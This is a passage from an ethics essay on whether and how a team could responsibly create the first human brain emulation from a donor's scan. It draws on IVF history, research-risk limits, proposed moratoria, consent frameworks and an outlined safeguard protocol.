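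The briefing would have to take place well before preservation. People often lose their memories of the hours before a serious brain injury, and something similar might happen with the last hours before preservation. Ana might also be in pain or heavily medicated by then. If the team repeated the briefing over several weeks, the scan would be more likely to capture her memory of it.

A briefing is least reliable in the runs where it matters most, because the fault that leaves an emulation confused may also damage its memory of the briefing or its control of the left hand. In run 2, the emulation could say only that something was wrong. A team that had promised to stop at the signal might be reassured when it saw none, even though the emulation had forgotten that it could give one.

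Some emulations would come from people who were never briefed, such as those whose brains were already in storage. Preparing a generic emulation built from many brains would require briefing all the donors, and even then it is unclear what a mixture of their memories would contain.

Telling a donor what to expect can also make her emulation's reports less reliable. If the team tells Ana that most emulations feel numb at first and then settle down, her emulation may report numbness because it expects to feel numb. The team could leave out what earlier emulations had felt, but a donor needs that information most of all for item 4. Her need to know should come first, so the researchers would have to accept weaker evidence.

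Even a good briefing gives the emulation no chance to refuse before it wakes up. Briefings also go out of date. Chalmers notes that people who have their brains preserved can leave instructions for what to do as technology develops, so Ana could ask the team to wait until the failure rate fell below some limit. That would make her emulation safer without telling it anything new. If she died in 2050 and the team ran the model in 2080, the emulation would wake up with thirty-year-old information about the risks. The team could put everything it had learned since 2050 into the next donor's briefing, but it could tell Ana's emulation only after starting it.

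## Whether early participants may be put at risk for later ones

Ana could ask the team to wait until emulation was safer, but it would become safer only if other people's emulations went first. If every donor made the same request, the failure rate would never fall. Some ethicists think that nobody may go first when the people at risk cannot consent.

### The case against any first trial

Paul Ramsey, a Christian ethicist at Princeton, argued this about in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory and transfer the embryo to the womb. He published his objections in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1972, six years before the first IVF birth. His testimony after that birth appears in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a collection of papers for a US government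 panel. His argument about the child's safety goes roughly like this:

1. Doctors may expose someone to a risk of grave injury without their consent only if that person also stands to benefit.
2. An IVF child cannot consent, and before conception there is no child who needs help. The benefit goes to the mother.
3. No earlier research can rule out that the procedure will injure the child.
4. So doctors may not create the first IVF child.
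5. Creating such children is the only way to find out whether the procedure is safe, so doctors may never find out.

Ramsey accepted that doctors may give a fetus a risky blood transfusion, because the fetus is already a patient and the transfusion may save it. He did not think more animal experiments would make IVF acceptable, since moving from animals to humans always brings unknown risks. He also worried about damage too subtle to detect. He quoted a doctor who said nobody could establish whether testing fluid from the womb during pregnancy lowered children's IQ by 5 or 10 points.

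The President's Council on Bioethics made a similar argument about cloning children in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002). It held that the risk to the child would have to be extremely low, arguably no greater than in ordinary conception. Animal experiments could not show this, because the same cloning technique gives very different results in different species. Before the first human attempt, the most anyone could say about whether cloning was safe enough would be "just possibly". The Council concluded that there seemed to be "no ethical way to try to discover" whether cloning could become safe.

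Defenders of cloning can reply that nobody consents to being born, so the child's lack of consent is irrelevant. The Council answers that most children don't face exceptional risks. If the cloners cannot ask the child, they have to justify going ahead.

### Does the argument apply to emulation?

Taken literally, Ramsey's argument would rule out ordinary parenthood. He thought even a small risk of grave injury was unacceptable, but every natural pregnancy carries such a risk, and no child agrees to it. According to LeRoy Walters, who surveyed the debate for the Ethics Advisory Board, the ethicist Joseph Fletcher replied that no researcher can guarantee that an experiment will do no harm, so a rule requiring this could stop all human research. Fletcher and some others would accept IVF if it was no riskier than natural conception.

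That is a sensible limit for IVF, but an emulation has no natural way of coming into existence to compare with. If the emulation is a new person, the team might compare its risks with those of a newborn baby. Roughly 3% of babies have a serious birth defect, and an early emulation would probably be far more likely to go wrong. If the emulation is Ana, she stays dead unless the team runs it. She is then more like the fetus that needs a transfusion, and she has also consented, so Ramsey's objection would not apply. The team would have to decide without knowing whether the emulation was Ana or someone new.

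The team could also limit the harm by pausing the emulation, an option fertility doctors don't have when a child is born with an injury. The team might therefore accept a fairly high chance that something will go wrong, if it can keep the bad experience very short. This is a good answer to Ramsey where the distress is obvious, but it does not help with suffering that nobody notices, which is the emulation's equivalent of the missing IQ points.

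In another respect, Ramsey's case is stronger against emulation than against IVF. Walters sets out a second version of the argument, in which the children damaged in early attempts are an immoral means to a good end. Robert Edwards, who developed IVF with Patrick Steptoe, hoped that each embryo he transferred would become a healthy child. But an emulation team would expect many of its early runs to be flawed, and would use the flaws to correct the model.

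Edwards also argued that if doctors waited for experiments on primates, many infertile couples would lose their chance of having children. Ana's scan, however, can stay in storage while the team does another ten years of animal work. Her emulation might miss years with people she loved, but it would usually still have the chance to exist. An emulation team therefore has less excuse than Edwards had for starting early.

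### What happened with IVF

Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England in July 1978. Ramsey told the panel that Brown could "in no way have a natural human life", partly because of the publicity. She grew up healthy and conceived two children naturally. The panel decided in 1979 that IVF was ethically acceptable, though controversial, as Christianity Today reported at the time.

*Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) reports an estimate of 10 to 13 million IVF births by 2018 and 13 to 17 million by 2024. Most of these children are healthy, but some problems are more common among them. *Congenital anomalies observed in children conceived through assisted reproductive technology* (Bhat, Dhyani and colleagues, 2025) combined 70 studies of IVF and related methods and found that birth defects were about 1.4 times as common as after natural conception. If 30 in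 1,000 naturally conceived children have a birth defect, about 42 in 1,000 children conceived with these methods would.

The procedure may not cause all of this difference. Infertile parents are often older or have health problems that could affect a child anyway, and the gap shrinks when researchers adjust for such factors. The studies' results also vary widely, and Bhat and colleagues calculate that the true ratio in a new setting could range from just under 1 to almost 2.

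Some effects of IVF might appear only later in life. *Imprinting Disorders and Epigenetic Alterations in Children Conceived by Assisted Reproductive Technologies* describes groups of IVF children who were twice as likely as others to have high blood pressure. Researchers have also found poorer blood vessel function in IVF adolescents, but not in adolescents whose parents had fertility problems and conceived without IVF. This suggests that handling the embryo may contribute. Researchers still disagree about whether IVF affects the risk of childhood cancer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assisted Reproductive Technology and Risk of Childhood Cancer* that earlier analyses did not properly account for the parents' infertility.

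At least one early practice was probably harmful. Most clinics used to grow embryos in about 20% oxygen, the level in ordinary air. *Epigenetic, environmental, and sex-specific programming of long-term health* (Rhon-Calderon, Hemphill and Bartolomei, 2026) reports that studies in mice, cattle and other mammals show that this much oxygen damages embryos and placentas. Some clinics began to lower the level in the 1990s, and about 5% is now common. The level in the womb may be closer to 2%.

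### Was the first attempt right, or only lucky?

A driver who speeds through a red light and hits nobody has still driven recklessly. Ramsey similarly thought that the early IVF trials would be wrong even if the children turned out well. Good results would mean that the risk to children was no longer a reason to condemn IVF, he said, although he also opposed it on other grounds, such as the harm he expected it to do to marriage and the family. But he still counted about two decades of unacceptable experiments, one decade to perfect the technique and another to show that it was safe. The President's Council on Bioethics agrees that IVF's success does not prove that the first attempts were ethical.

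They are right that the decision has to be judged by what Edwards and Steptoe could have known. There was little evidence from animals. Benjamin Brackett, a researcher who wanted more of it, counted fewer than 200 rabbits, a similar number of mice and fewer than 50 rats born after IVF. Scientists had done little work on primates and had paid little attention to abnormalities in the offspring.

But Edwards also had a biological reason for confidence. An embryo's cells have not yet specialised in the first few days, so if some die, the others can usually replace them. He expected a damaged embryo either to recover or to stop developing. Even Ramsey understood why the risk of deformity was very low. The first attempt seems to have been a reasonable risk as far as deformity was concerned, and the later results support Edwards's reasoning. He had much weaker grounds for confidence about a child's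 blood pressure at sixteen, and if that has turned out fairly well, he was partly lucky.

Other doctors were less lucky. From the 1940s, many gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, most of whom were by then in their teens or early twenties. We should consider DES as well as IVF when judging whether bold first attempts turn out well.

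IVF is also a poor precedent for emulation. The President's Council on Bioethics distinguishes IVF from cloning because, once egg and sperm have joined, the embryo follows a process that evolved over millions of years. No natural process takes over when a team starts an emulation, and every part of the model depends on the team having understood the brain correctly. A failed emulation might also be a frightened adult, whereas most failed IVF embryos stop growing before they have a nervous system.

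### Using people merely as a means

Immanuel Kant held that we may use people as a means only if we also treat them as ends. Researchers use a volunteer in a drug trial, but she knows what they want from her and has agreed to provide it. The surgeons who learned to operate on newborns' hearts did not have the babies' consent, but each operation was an attempt to save that baby, and what the surgeons learned was a by-product.

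One test of the difference is whether the team would go ahead if it could learn nothing. The surgeon would still operate, because the baby would probably die otherwise. Suppose Ana's team thinks run 1 has a 5% chance of producing a healthy emulation and a 30% chance of producing one in distress. It would hardly start that run for the emulation's sake. If it goes ahead because it needs the data, it uses whoever wakes up merely as a means, even if it regrets the distress. Run 3 might pass, because by then the team has good reason to expect a life worth living.

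A low average risk does little to show that the first person has been treated fairly. On the invented learning curve from earlier, 10,000 runs produce about 99 failures, an average risk of 1%, but the risk in run 1 is 50%. A defender of early runs might answer that the risk is fair when everyone shares it, and people who did not know which run they would be in might well accept a 1% risk. But whoever wakes up in run 1 cannot swap places with someone in run 9,000.

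Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the group that bears the risks of research should be likely to benefit from its results. Early emulations could benefit if the team used what it learned to repair them before it made new ones. A company would be exploiting its failed early emulations if it left them in storage while selling safe emulation to wealthy clients.

### How much risk is too much

Consent can justify a good deal of risk. Adults may climb dangerous mountains or give a kidney to a stranger, although the operation in rare cases kills the donor. Many people think research should still have a limit, because researchers arrange the danger and volunteers often underestimate it. The Nuremberg Code forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will cause death or disabling injury. In 2012 the bioethicist David Resnik proposed that healthy volunteers should face no more than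 a 1% chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability.

Resnik's 1% limit is meant for people who consent. An emulation that has not consented should have at least as much protection, and American rules for research on children are already stricter. But a team could not show that it had met even the 1% limit before its first human run, since that would take 299 runs without a failure. The team would have to rely on animal results and its own estimates, which an independent group would need to check.

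A limit on probability alone would also ignore how long distress lasts. A run with a 10% chance of one minute's distress has an expected distress of six seconds, while a run with a 1% chance of a year's distress has an expected distress of about 88 hours. Resnik's figure, applied mechanically, might rule out the short run and allow the long one. A better limit for emulation would cover both how likely distress is and how long it could last before the team stopped it.

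Compensation could make the arrangement fairer afterwards, but US law does not generally require researchers to compensate people they injure. Ramsey wanted state legislatures to let children damaged by IVF sue, hoping that the threat of lawsuits would stop doctors from using IVF at all. Courts had rejected similar "wrongful life" claims on the grounds that the plaintiffs would not otherwise have existed.

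Compensation for an emulation's suffering can easily go to the wrong person. If a company gives Ana a million dollars and her emulation then suffers, her heirs will probably have the money. The emulation would need computing time, care and a serious attempt at repair, and the law might have to change before it could own anything or sue. Even generous compensation would not make up for the lack of consent. If it did, a company would be entitled to experiment on anyone it could afford to pay afterwards.

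### Who should go first

Feygin and colleagues want the first donors to be healthy volunteers aged 21 to 65. They would advertise worldwide, test applicants' personalities and then have the finalists live with the research team for as long as the budget allowed. They favour people who are contented, compassionate and good at describing their own feelings. They would exclude anyone with a brain injury, dementia, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violence.

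These criteria are mainly meant to protect everybody else, because Feygin and her co-authors expect the emulation to become superintelligent. Some would also help the emulation. A contented person might cope better with waking up in a computer, and someone who can describe her feelings could tell the team what was wrong. Choosing a very compassionate person could be bad for the emulation, though, because it might put up with painful tests for the sake of future patients when it would do better to refuse.

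They assume that the donor will still be alive after the scan, and they want the project to support her for the rest of her life. She would need that support, because her emulation would know all her secrets and many of her family's. But if the scan is destructive, it would kill a healthy 30-year-old recruit, or at best end her biological life decades early. That would exceed any limit on research risk that anyone has seriously proposed.

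| First donor | What the donor risks | What the emulation risks |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteer, destructive scan | Decades of life | Faults in the method |
| Healthy volunteer, non-destructive scan | Mostly her privacy | The same faults, while someone else lives the life it remembers |
| Dying patient, destructive scan | Perhaps days or weeks of life | The same faults, plus any effects of illness and medication on the brain |
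| Researcher | The same as any other donor with that type of scan | The same faults, but it would understand them better |

Feygin and her co-authors would also like to upload several people in the first round, so that the donors could support one another. This would be kind to the donors, but if the first five emulations start together, a fault that the team could have found by running one first may hurt all five, as one drug hurt all six men in the London antibody trial.

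The argument for choosing dying patients as donors is that they have the least to lose. In January 2022, surgeons in Maryland transplanted a genetically modified pig's heart into David Bennett, who was dying and did not qualify for a human heart. He lived for two months after the surgery. Bennett accepted the risk himself, and he stood to gain from it. Ana is in the same position only if the emulation is her. If it is someone else, choosing a dying donor spares a healthy person by moving most of the risk onto someone who never volunteered.

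Using a dying donor can also be worse for the emulation. Strokes, brain tumours and months of strong painkillers could leave traces in the scan, and the emulation's most recent memories would be of dying. A patient with a failing heart and a healthy brain would be a better choice than one with dementia, even if the patient with dementia were keener to take part. Dying donors also need more protection from pressure and false hope.

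Researchers could volunteer themselves. Under the Nuremberg Code, an experiment likely to kill or disable is "perhaps" acceptable if the doctors running it are also subjects. A researcher understands the risks better than any outsider, and her emulation would wake up knowing how the model worked, so it might recognise a fault that Ana's emulation could describe only as something being wrong. But her colleagues would be studying a friend, and both they and the emulation might be reluctant to end a project to which she had given her career. For reasons like these, Feygin and her co-authors would bar members of the research team from taking part. A retired scientist from another laboratory might have much of the same knowledge but face less pressure.

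People tend to trust researchers who try a procedure on themselves first, because it suggests that they believe it is safe. This trust makes sense when the researcher bears the risk, as when a doctor drinks a culture of bacteria, or a researcher accepts a destructive scan and expects to wake up as the emulation. But if a researcher has a non-destructive scan and the run goes badly, the emulation will suffer and she will not.

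## Safeguards and the wrongs they answer

Existing research rules would protect any brain donor far better than they would protect her emulation. In the United States, the main rules are federal regulations known as the Common Rule, which define a human subject as a "living individual" whom researchers study by interacting with her or using identifiable private information about her. Ana is a human subject while the team records her brain activity, so the team needs her consent and normally an ethics board's approval. Once she dies, she is no longer a human subject. Laws on anatomical gifts still require permission to use her body, but no board has to ask whether the experiment is worth doing.

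The emulation may be an individual, but a regulator would probably not call it living. The rules might protect Ana's daughter more than the emulation, because she is alive and the team could learn private facts about her whenever it tested the emulation's memory. The Common Rule also applies mainly to research that the federal government conducts or funds, so a privately funded company might not have to follow it.

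The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) partly protects a dead donor by covering identifiable human material and data. According to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024), the latest revision calls for consent to any "foreseeable secondary use" of participants' stored tissue and data. Someone who left her brain to Alzheimer's research could hardly have foreseen an emulation. The declaration doesn't define "human participants", which leaves open whether an emulation is one. If it is, the declaration already requires a representative for an emulation that can't consent, and respect for its objections. But the declaration isn't law, so a company could ignore it.

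### A ban until 2050

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial suffering*, proposes a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Researchers would use the time to study suffering and refine the ban as they learned more. He fears an "explosion" of suffering, since artificial minds could far outnumber biological ones. In the Sentience Institute's *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he says anyone who wants to minimise suffering should "always err on the side of caution".

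While it lasted, a moratorium would prevent everything an emulation could complain about, including being started without being asked. Ana would lose less than it seems, because the team could still preserve her brain and wait. If Schons is right that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s, a ban ending in 2050 would delay it by only a few years. But the ban might also stop the work on mice and monkeys that would make a human attempt safer, and someone would still have to be the first person emulated when it ended.

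Wolfson (2026), in *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research*, objects that competing companies won't hold back, and that consciousness may emerge by accident in systems built for other purposes. These objections are stronger against a ban on conscious AI in general than against a ban on human emulation, because nobody slices and images a whole brain by accident, and a project that needs 20,000 graphics processors is hard to hide. Chomanski warns that a ban could create a black market run by unscrupulous people, which would become more likely as the technique got cheaper.

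*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's case rests on a category error. If that means software isn't the kind of thing that can suffer, the objection assumes that functionalism is false, while a moratorium needs only a real possibility that it is true. A more troubling objection is that a ban also prevents good lives. If run 3 could have given Ana thirty more happy years, refusing to start it isn't obviously the cautious choice.

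Metzinger also suggests a way to make a ban unnecessary. He thinks suffering requires consciousness, a sense of self, states that feel bad, and an inability to step back from those states and see them as products of one's own mind. Engineers who could reliably leave out any one of these would prevent suffering. That might work for a generic brain model used to test drugs. But Ana agreed to the scan because she hoped to wake up as herself, and a model without a sense of self could not give her that.

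### A presumption against starting

Basl makes a milder proposal in *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness*. He imagines scientists who inject human stem cells into the brains of guppies, hoping to make cheap subjects for research on Parkinson's disease. They plan to look after the fish as they would any other guppies. If the experiment might give the fish minds much more like ours, treating them as ordinary guppies would almost certainly be wrong, because the scientists would owe them much more. A team would make the same mistake if it cared for an emulation only by backing up its files.

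Basl concludes there is a presumption against creating artificial consciousness, which researchers can override in three ways. They can show they are very unlikely to create anyone whose interests matter. They can find out what is good and bad for whoever they create and treat that being accordingly. Or they can show the research is valuable enough to justify the harm. He puts the burden of proof on the researchers because they are trying to succeed and so can't assume they will fail.

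Ana's team could not use the first of these justifications for a human emulation. The second is demanding but reasonable, and would require the team to study distress in emulated animals before starting a human emulation. The appeal to valuable research is dangerous because nearly every team thinks its research is valuable. Basl accepts that how much this appeal can excuse depends on which moral theory is correct. A utilitarian might let large benefits outweigh an emulation's suffering, while a Kantian would allow this much less often.

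Someone outside the team should therefore judge whether the researchers have overcome the presumption. Basl and Schwitzgebel propose committees of scientists, ethicists and members of the public, modelled on those that oversee animal and stem-cell research. Such a committee would fill part of the gap in the Common Rule, but its members would need a way to tell whether an emulation was suffering.

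### Preventing suffering, or finding it

Besides the virtual painkillers described earlier, Sandberg suggested to Live Science that engineers could leave pain systems out of emulated animals. But pain teaches animals to avoid damage, and *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) expresses doubt that anything could do this without suffering. People born unable to feel pain injure themselves constantly and often die young. An emulation in a simulated room would be safer, since it can't burn its hand unless someone has programmed burns. The greater problem is that the team couldn't use an emulated mouse without a pain system to find faults in how the software models pain, so the first fully modelled pain system might belong to an emulated human.

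A strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent (AMP) deals with suffering that nobody would otherwise notice. It begins with a variation on Chalmers's chip-replacement argument. Suppose Ana looks at a red apple while surgeons replace her neurons with equivalent chips. If the silicon brain saw green, some small replacement along the way must have changed her experience a great deal. By switching those parts back and forth, the surgeons could make the apple look red, then green, while she insisted that nothing had changed. It is hard to believe that a healthy, rational person could be so wrong about her own experience. So if a healthy human brain could become a digital one through a series of equivalent replacements, each involving no more than a tenth of the brain, the two probably have similar experiences.

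AMP would allow only digital minds that passed this test. Operators would then watch the emulation for activity that accompanies suffering in human brains and keep it out of those states. This strategy suits emulation better than other ways of making digital minds, because a good emulation works like a human brain.

The models in runs 1 and 2 did not work like Ana's brain. No series of harmless replacements connects them to her, so their activity might not mean what the same activity would have meant in her. AMP would forbid both runs, but only if the team could tell without starting the models that they would fail the test. AMP is therefore much better at protecting good emulations from bad experiences than at protecting flawed ones. The basic version also excludes human brains affected by drugs or psychiatric illness, so a dying donor on heavy painkillers might not qualify.

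AMP conflicts with Sandberg's proposal because an emulation without a pain centre no longer matches a healthy human brain. A strict version of AMP might stop the team from telling the emulation that Ana had died, since the news could cause grief. A looser version would allow limited suffering that benefited the sufferer. None of these methods gives the emulation a say, since a team can keep someone free of pain without asking what she wants.

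### Consent by degrees

Wolfson tries to give possibly conscious systems some say. The difficulty is that researchers shouldn't perform a harmful test on such a system without its consent, but can't know whether it is able to consent until they have tested it. Wolfson's solution is to base protection on what the system visibly does:

1. Systems that show no sign of experience get the same protection as laboratory equipment.
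2. Systems that show signs such as distress, lasting preferences or talk about their own states go through an assessment of five capacities: acting on their own initiative, affecting the world, using information, moral reasoning and thinking ahead.
3. Beings known or strongly presumed to be conscious, such as humans, come under ordinary research ethics.

The assessment gives a score from 1 to 5 for autonomy and another for protection, and normally one falls as the other rises. In one of Wolfson's examples, an AI scores 4 for using information and thinking ahead but only 2 for acting on its own initiative. It gets 2 for autonomy and 4 for protection. Researchers listen to its preferences, but an advocate makes most of the decisions, and they agree in advance which signs of distress will end the experiment.

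Every system in the middle group gets an advocate, even if it says yes to everything. Research stops automatically if the system begins to refuse in ways that suggest it is becoming able to consent. Wolfson doesn't think every "no" should end an experiment, since a thermostat also "refuses" to heat a warm room, and a confused system may not understand the question. But pausing an emulation is easy and usually does it little harm, so Ana's team could pause it at any apparent refusal and then work out what the refusal meant.

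These procedures suit run 2, in which the emulation is lucid but too distressed to make decisions, better than run 3. A calm, intelligent emulation would score 5 for autonomy and only 1 for protection, on the assumption that capable beings can look after themselves. But the emulation in run 3 could not stop an engineer from deleting it, however intelligent it is, so it needs the highest score on both scales.

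Another weakness, which run 1 illustrates, is that a system that can't show its feelings gets no protection. Wolfson considers such cases rare because people need years of meditation to separate what they feel from how they behave. But in a faulty emulation, a broken connection between the circuits for fear and speech might be enough. Wolfson also says that a person with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but almost completely paralysed, keeps her full status because everyone already knew she was conscious. The same rule protects run 1 if it is Ana, but if it is somebody new, it might count as equipment. It would be safer to give every human emulation the higher status than to let its treatment depend on a question nobody can answer.

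Wolfson thinks the strongest evidence of consciousness would be a system that showed distress when cut off from all input, without having been trained to. An emulation should never undergo this test. A faithful copy of a human brain would show distress whether or not it felt any, so the test would be uninformative, and it would also be cruel if the emulation was conscious.

The procedures also contain a loophole. When a system cannot decide for itself, Wolfson would allow research that clearly benefits that system or "its class". For the emulation in run 1, that class might be all future emulations, which would let the team use whoever woke up in that run for the benefit of others.

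### Who protects the emulation from its protectors

Chomanski addresses the problem that remains in run 3, where a competent adult is at someone else's mercy. He borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish, only he can provide it, and he is free to withhold it. She is less vulnerable if several independent people could supply what she needs, if she needs it less, or if rules limit his freedom to refuse. An emulation needs computing power to exist, and at first only one company may be able to provide it.

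His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Lasting vulnerability of this kind is normally bad for an adult, and an emulation cannot agree to it beforehand.
2. As with the genie's offer to Balthasar, imposing it can still be permissible if nobody will exploit it.
3. Most real people are neither saints nor sadists. They mainly follow their own interests, and sometimes they don't know how to help.
4. So whether it is permissible to create emulations depends largely on whether institutions give people selfish reasons to protect them.
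5. Regulators are self-interested too, so it is risky to rely on a single protector that the emulation cannot leave.

To support the last step, Chomanski looks at institutions that already protect vulnerable people. A government could license emulation teams, but companies with money at stake would try to influence who got a licence. Several studies have found that child protection investigations made no difference to children's wellbeing. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether ethics boards protect the people in experiments. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals and the species that laboratories use most, rats and mice.

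Sandberg has suggested that emulations should own the hardware they run on, and that encryption could help prevent tampering. Chomanski replies that somebody would have to enforce the ownership, and might be no more trustworthy than the engineers. Voters could in theory hold officials to account, but he doubts that many would bother to find out how emulations were doing.

Chomanski would rather have competing protection agencies. Emulations could earn money, pay an agency to guard them, and switch to a rival if the first agency did a bad job. They might also choose their citizenship, so that countries competed for their taxes. Emulated animals couldn't do any of this, so he would let other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits that this would give potential plaintiffs a reason to hope for abuse, and suggests that companies insuring the laboratories might help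 prevent it.

Being able to leave is a valuable protection, but Chomanski examines existing institutions more critically than his own proposal. The lack of good measurements doesn't show that ethics boards fail, and no agency of the kind he describes has any record. He acknowledges that companies could create emulations in secret, though he thinks a large laboratory would find this difficult and that agencies might detect it from the laboratory's energy use. He also acknowledges that countries could compete for research by weakening their definitions of abuse, and he isn't sure how to prevent that.

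The market would help the first emulations least. The emulation in run 2 has no income and can't compare agencies. Even for the one in run 3, there may be no other company with the computers to run it. Moving an emulation also means copying it, so the old provider could secretly keep a version. And an emulation that the team reset after mistreating it would know of no reason to leave.

Chomanski suggests in a footnote that donors who will survive as their emulations could arrange protection before the scan. Ana could go further and sign a contract protecting whoever wakes up, whether or not it is her. She would then be using her right to choose on behalf of someone who doesn't have that right yet.

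### A protocol for Ana's experiment

None of these safeguards is enough by itself, but a team could combine them. The table separates published ideas from additions that seem to follow from the problems with those ideas.

| Safeguard | Published proposal | Added by inference |
|---|---|---|
| Animal stages | Start with the simplest system and move on when it works (Foresight Institute) | Fix the pass marks in advance and let outsiders apply them |
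| Briefing before the scan | Train donors for a long time (Feygin and colleagues) | Ana practises a stop signal and meets the advocate |
| Advocate | Require one for any possibly conscious system (Wolfson) | Ana chooses the advocate, and a trust pays |
| Early disclosure | Avoid large-scale deception (Bradley and Saad) | The advocate explains the situation before any test |
| Distress and refusal | Give the system a way to withdraw (Wolfson) | Silence also stops the run |
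| Pausing | Stop if distress grows, whatever the schedule (Wolfson) | Anyone may pause, but only the advocate may allow a restart |
| Long-term care | Look after damaged emulations (Sandberg) | Raise the money before the first run |

The team should set the pass marks early, because people who have spent ten years emulating mice will want to believe their emulations are good enough. One possible mark is 59 emulations in a row, each from a different mouse, with no serious fault. This would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate for similar mice was below 5%, provided the team noticed every failure.

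The team could test how often it misses pain by recording brain activity in living mice recovering from ordinary veterinary operations, with some recordings made before a painkiller and some after. Analysts who didn't know which recordings were which would try to pick out the animals in pain. If they missed a third of them, the team would not be ready to judge an emulation. Monkeys would come next, with the same requirements, and an outside group would have the right to sue on behalf of the emulated animals.

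Before any human run long enough for someone to be conscious, an independent committee would decide whether the run was worth starting even if the team learned nothing from it. Run 1 failed that test. In Ana's case, the team would have had to keep working on animals, small circuits and runs of a few hundredths of a second until it had good reason to expect something like run 3.

Ana would choose her advocate from several independent organisations, and the emulation could switch to another later. A second organisation would hold one of two encryption keys, so nobody could copy or delete the emulation unless both keyholders agreed. This follows Chomanski's reasoning, since no single protector would be in control. It would also slow decisions, and the organisations might disagree, so pausing the emulation should need neither key.

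During her briefing, Ana would record a message to the emulation. The advocate would play it as soon as the emulation could understand a sentence, then explain what it was, what was known to be wrong with it and how to stop. io9's list of proposed rights for emulations includes a right not to be experimented on, so the team would start no memory tests until the emulation had explained the situation in its own words and agreed to the tests. If it refused, the team would cancel the tests and keep the emulation running.

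A confused emulation might forget the stop signal, so the system could ask it regularly whether it wanted to continue, and pause if it didn't answer. If the system asked once a minute and a contented emulation missed 1% of the questions, there would be a 45% chance of at least one unnecessary pause in an hour. That rate is acceptable during short early runs, and the system could ask less often as the emulation proved reliable. An emulation in pain might still say yes out of politeness or fear, so the team would also have to monitor its brain activity.

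Early runs should never go faster than natural speed. If an emulation ran a thousand times faster, a problem that the staff took one minute to notice would last almost 17 hours for anyone inside. When a run stopped because of distress, the team could not just reset the emulation and hope for a better result, but would have to find a likely cause before asking the advocate to allow a restart.

Long-term care would be the most expensive safeguard. If each of the 20,000 processors cost $2 an hour, one emulation would cost about $350 million a year to run. A fund earning 3% a year after inflation would need almost $12 billion to pay for that indefinitely. The $2 price is an assumption, and computing will probably get cheaper, but the cost is large even for a project that Schons expects to need tens of billions of dollars. The team should therefore start no more potentially conscious emulations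 than it could afford to look after. Schwitzgebel and Garza think people would probably owe more to human-like artificial minds than to human strangers, so a company could not reasonably leave this bill to charity.

### What the protocol leaves unanswered

Even if everyone followed these rules, the emulation would still wake up without having been asked. Ana can arrange an advocate, a trust and a way to stop, but these help only once the run has started. If the emulation is Ana, her consent may answer this complaint. If it is somebody new, the protocol gives that person the best available chance of a good life and a quick way out of a bad one, which makes the wrong less serious but doesn't remove it.

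The team could also miss suffering that looked unlike anything in a mouse, a monkey or a living human. The committee might approve a run for good reasons and still be mistaken, and the emulated person would then suffer for a discovery that protected others. The team could owe that person an apology and years of care, even though it had followed every rule.

Ana's emulation would also remain dependent on other people. A trust can run out of money, both key holders can become corrupt, and a later government can change the law. The emulation might live for centuries, and no contract Ana signed could guarantee that people would honour it for that long.
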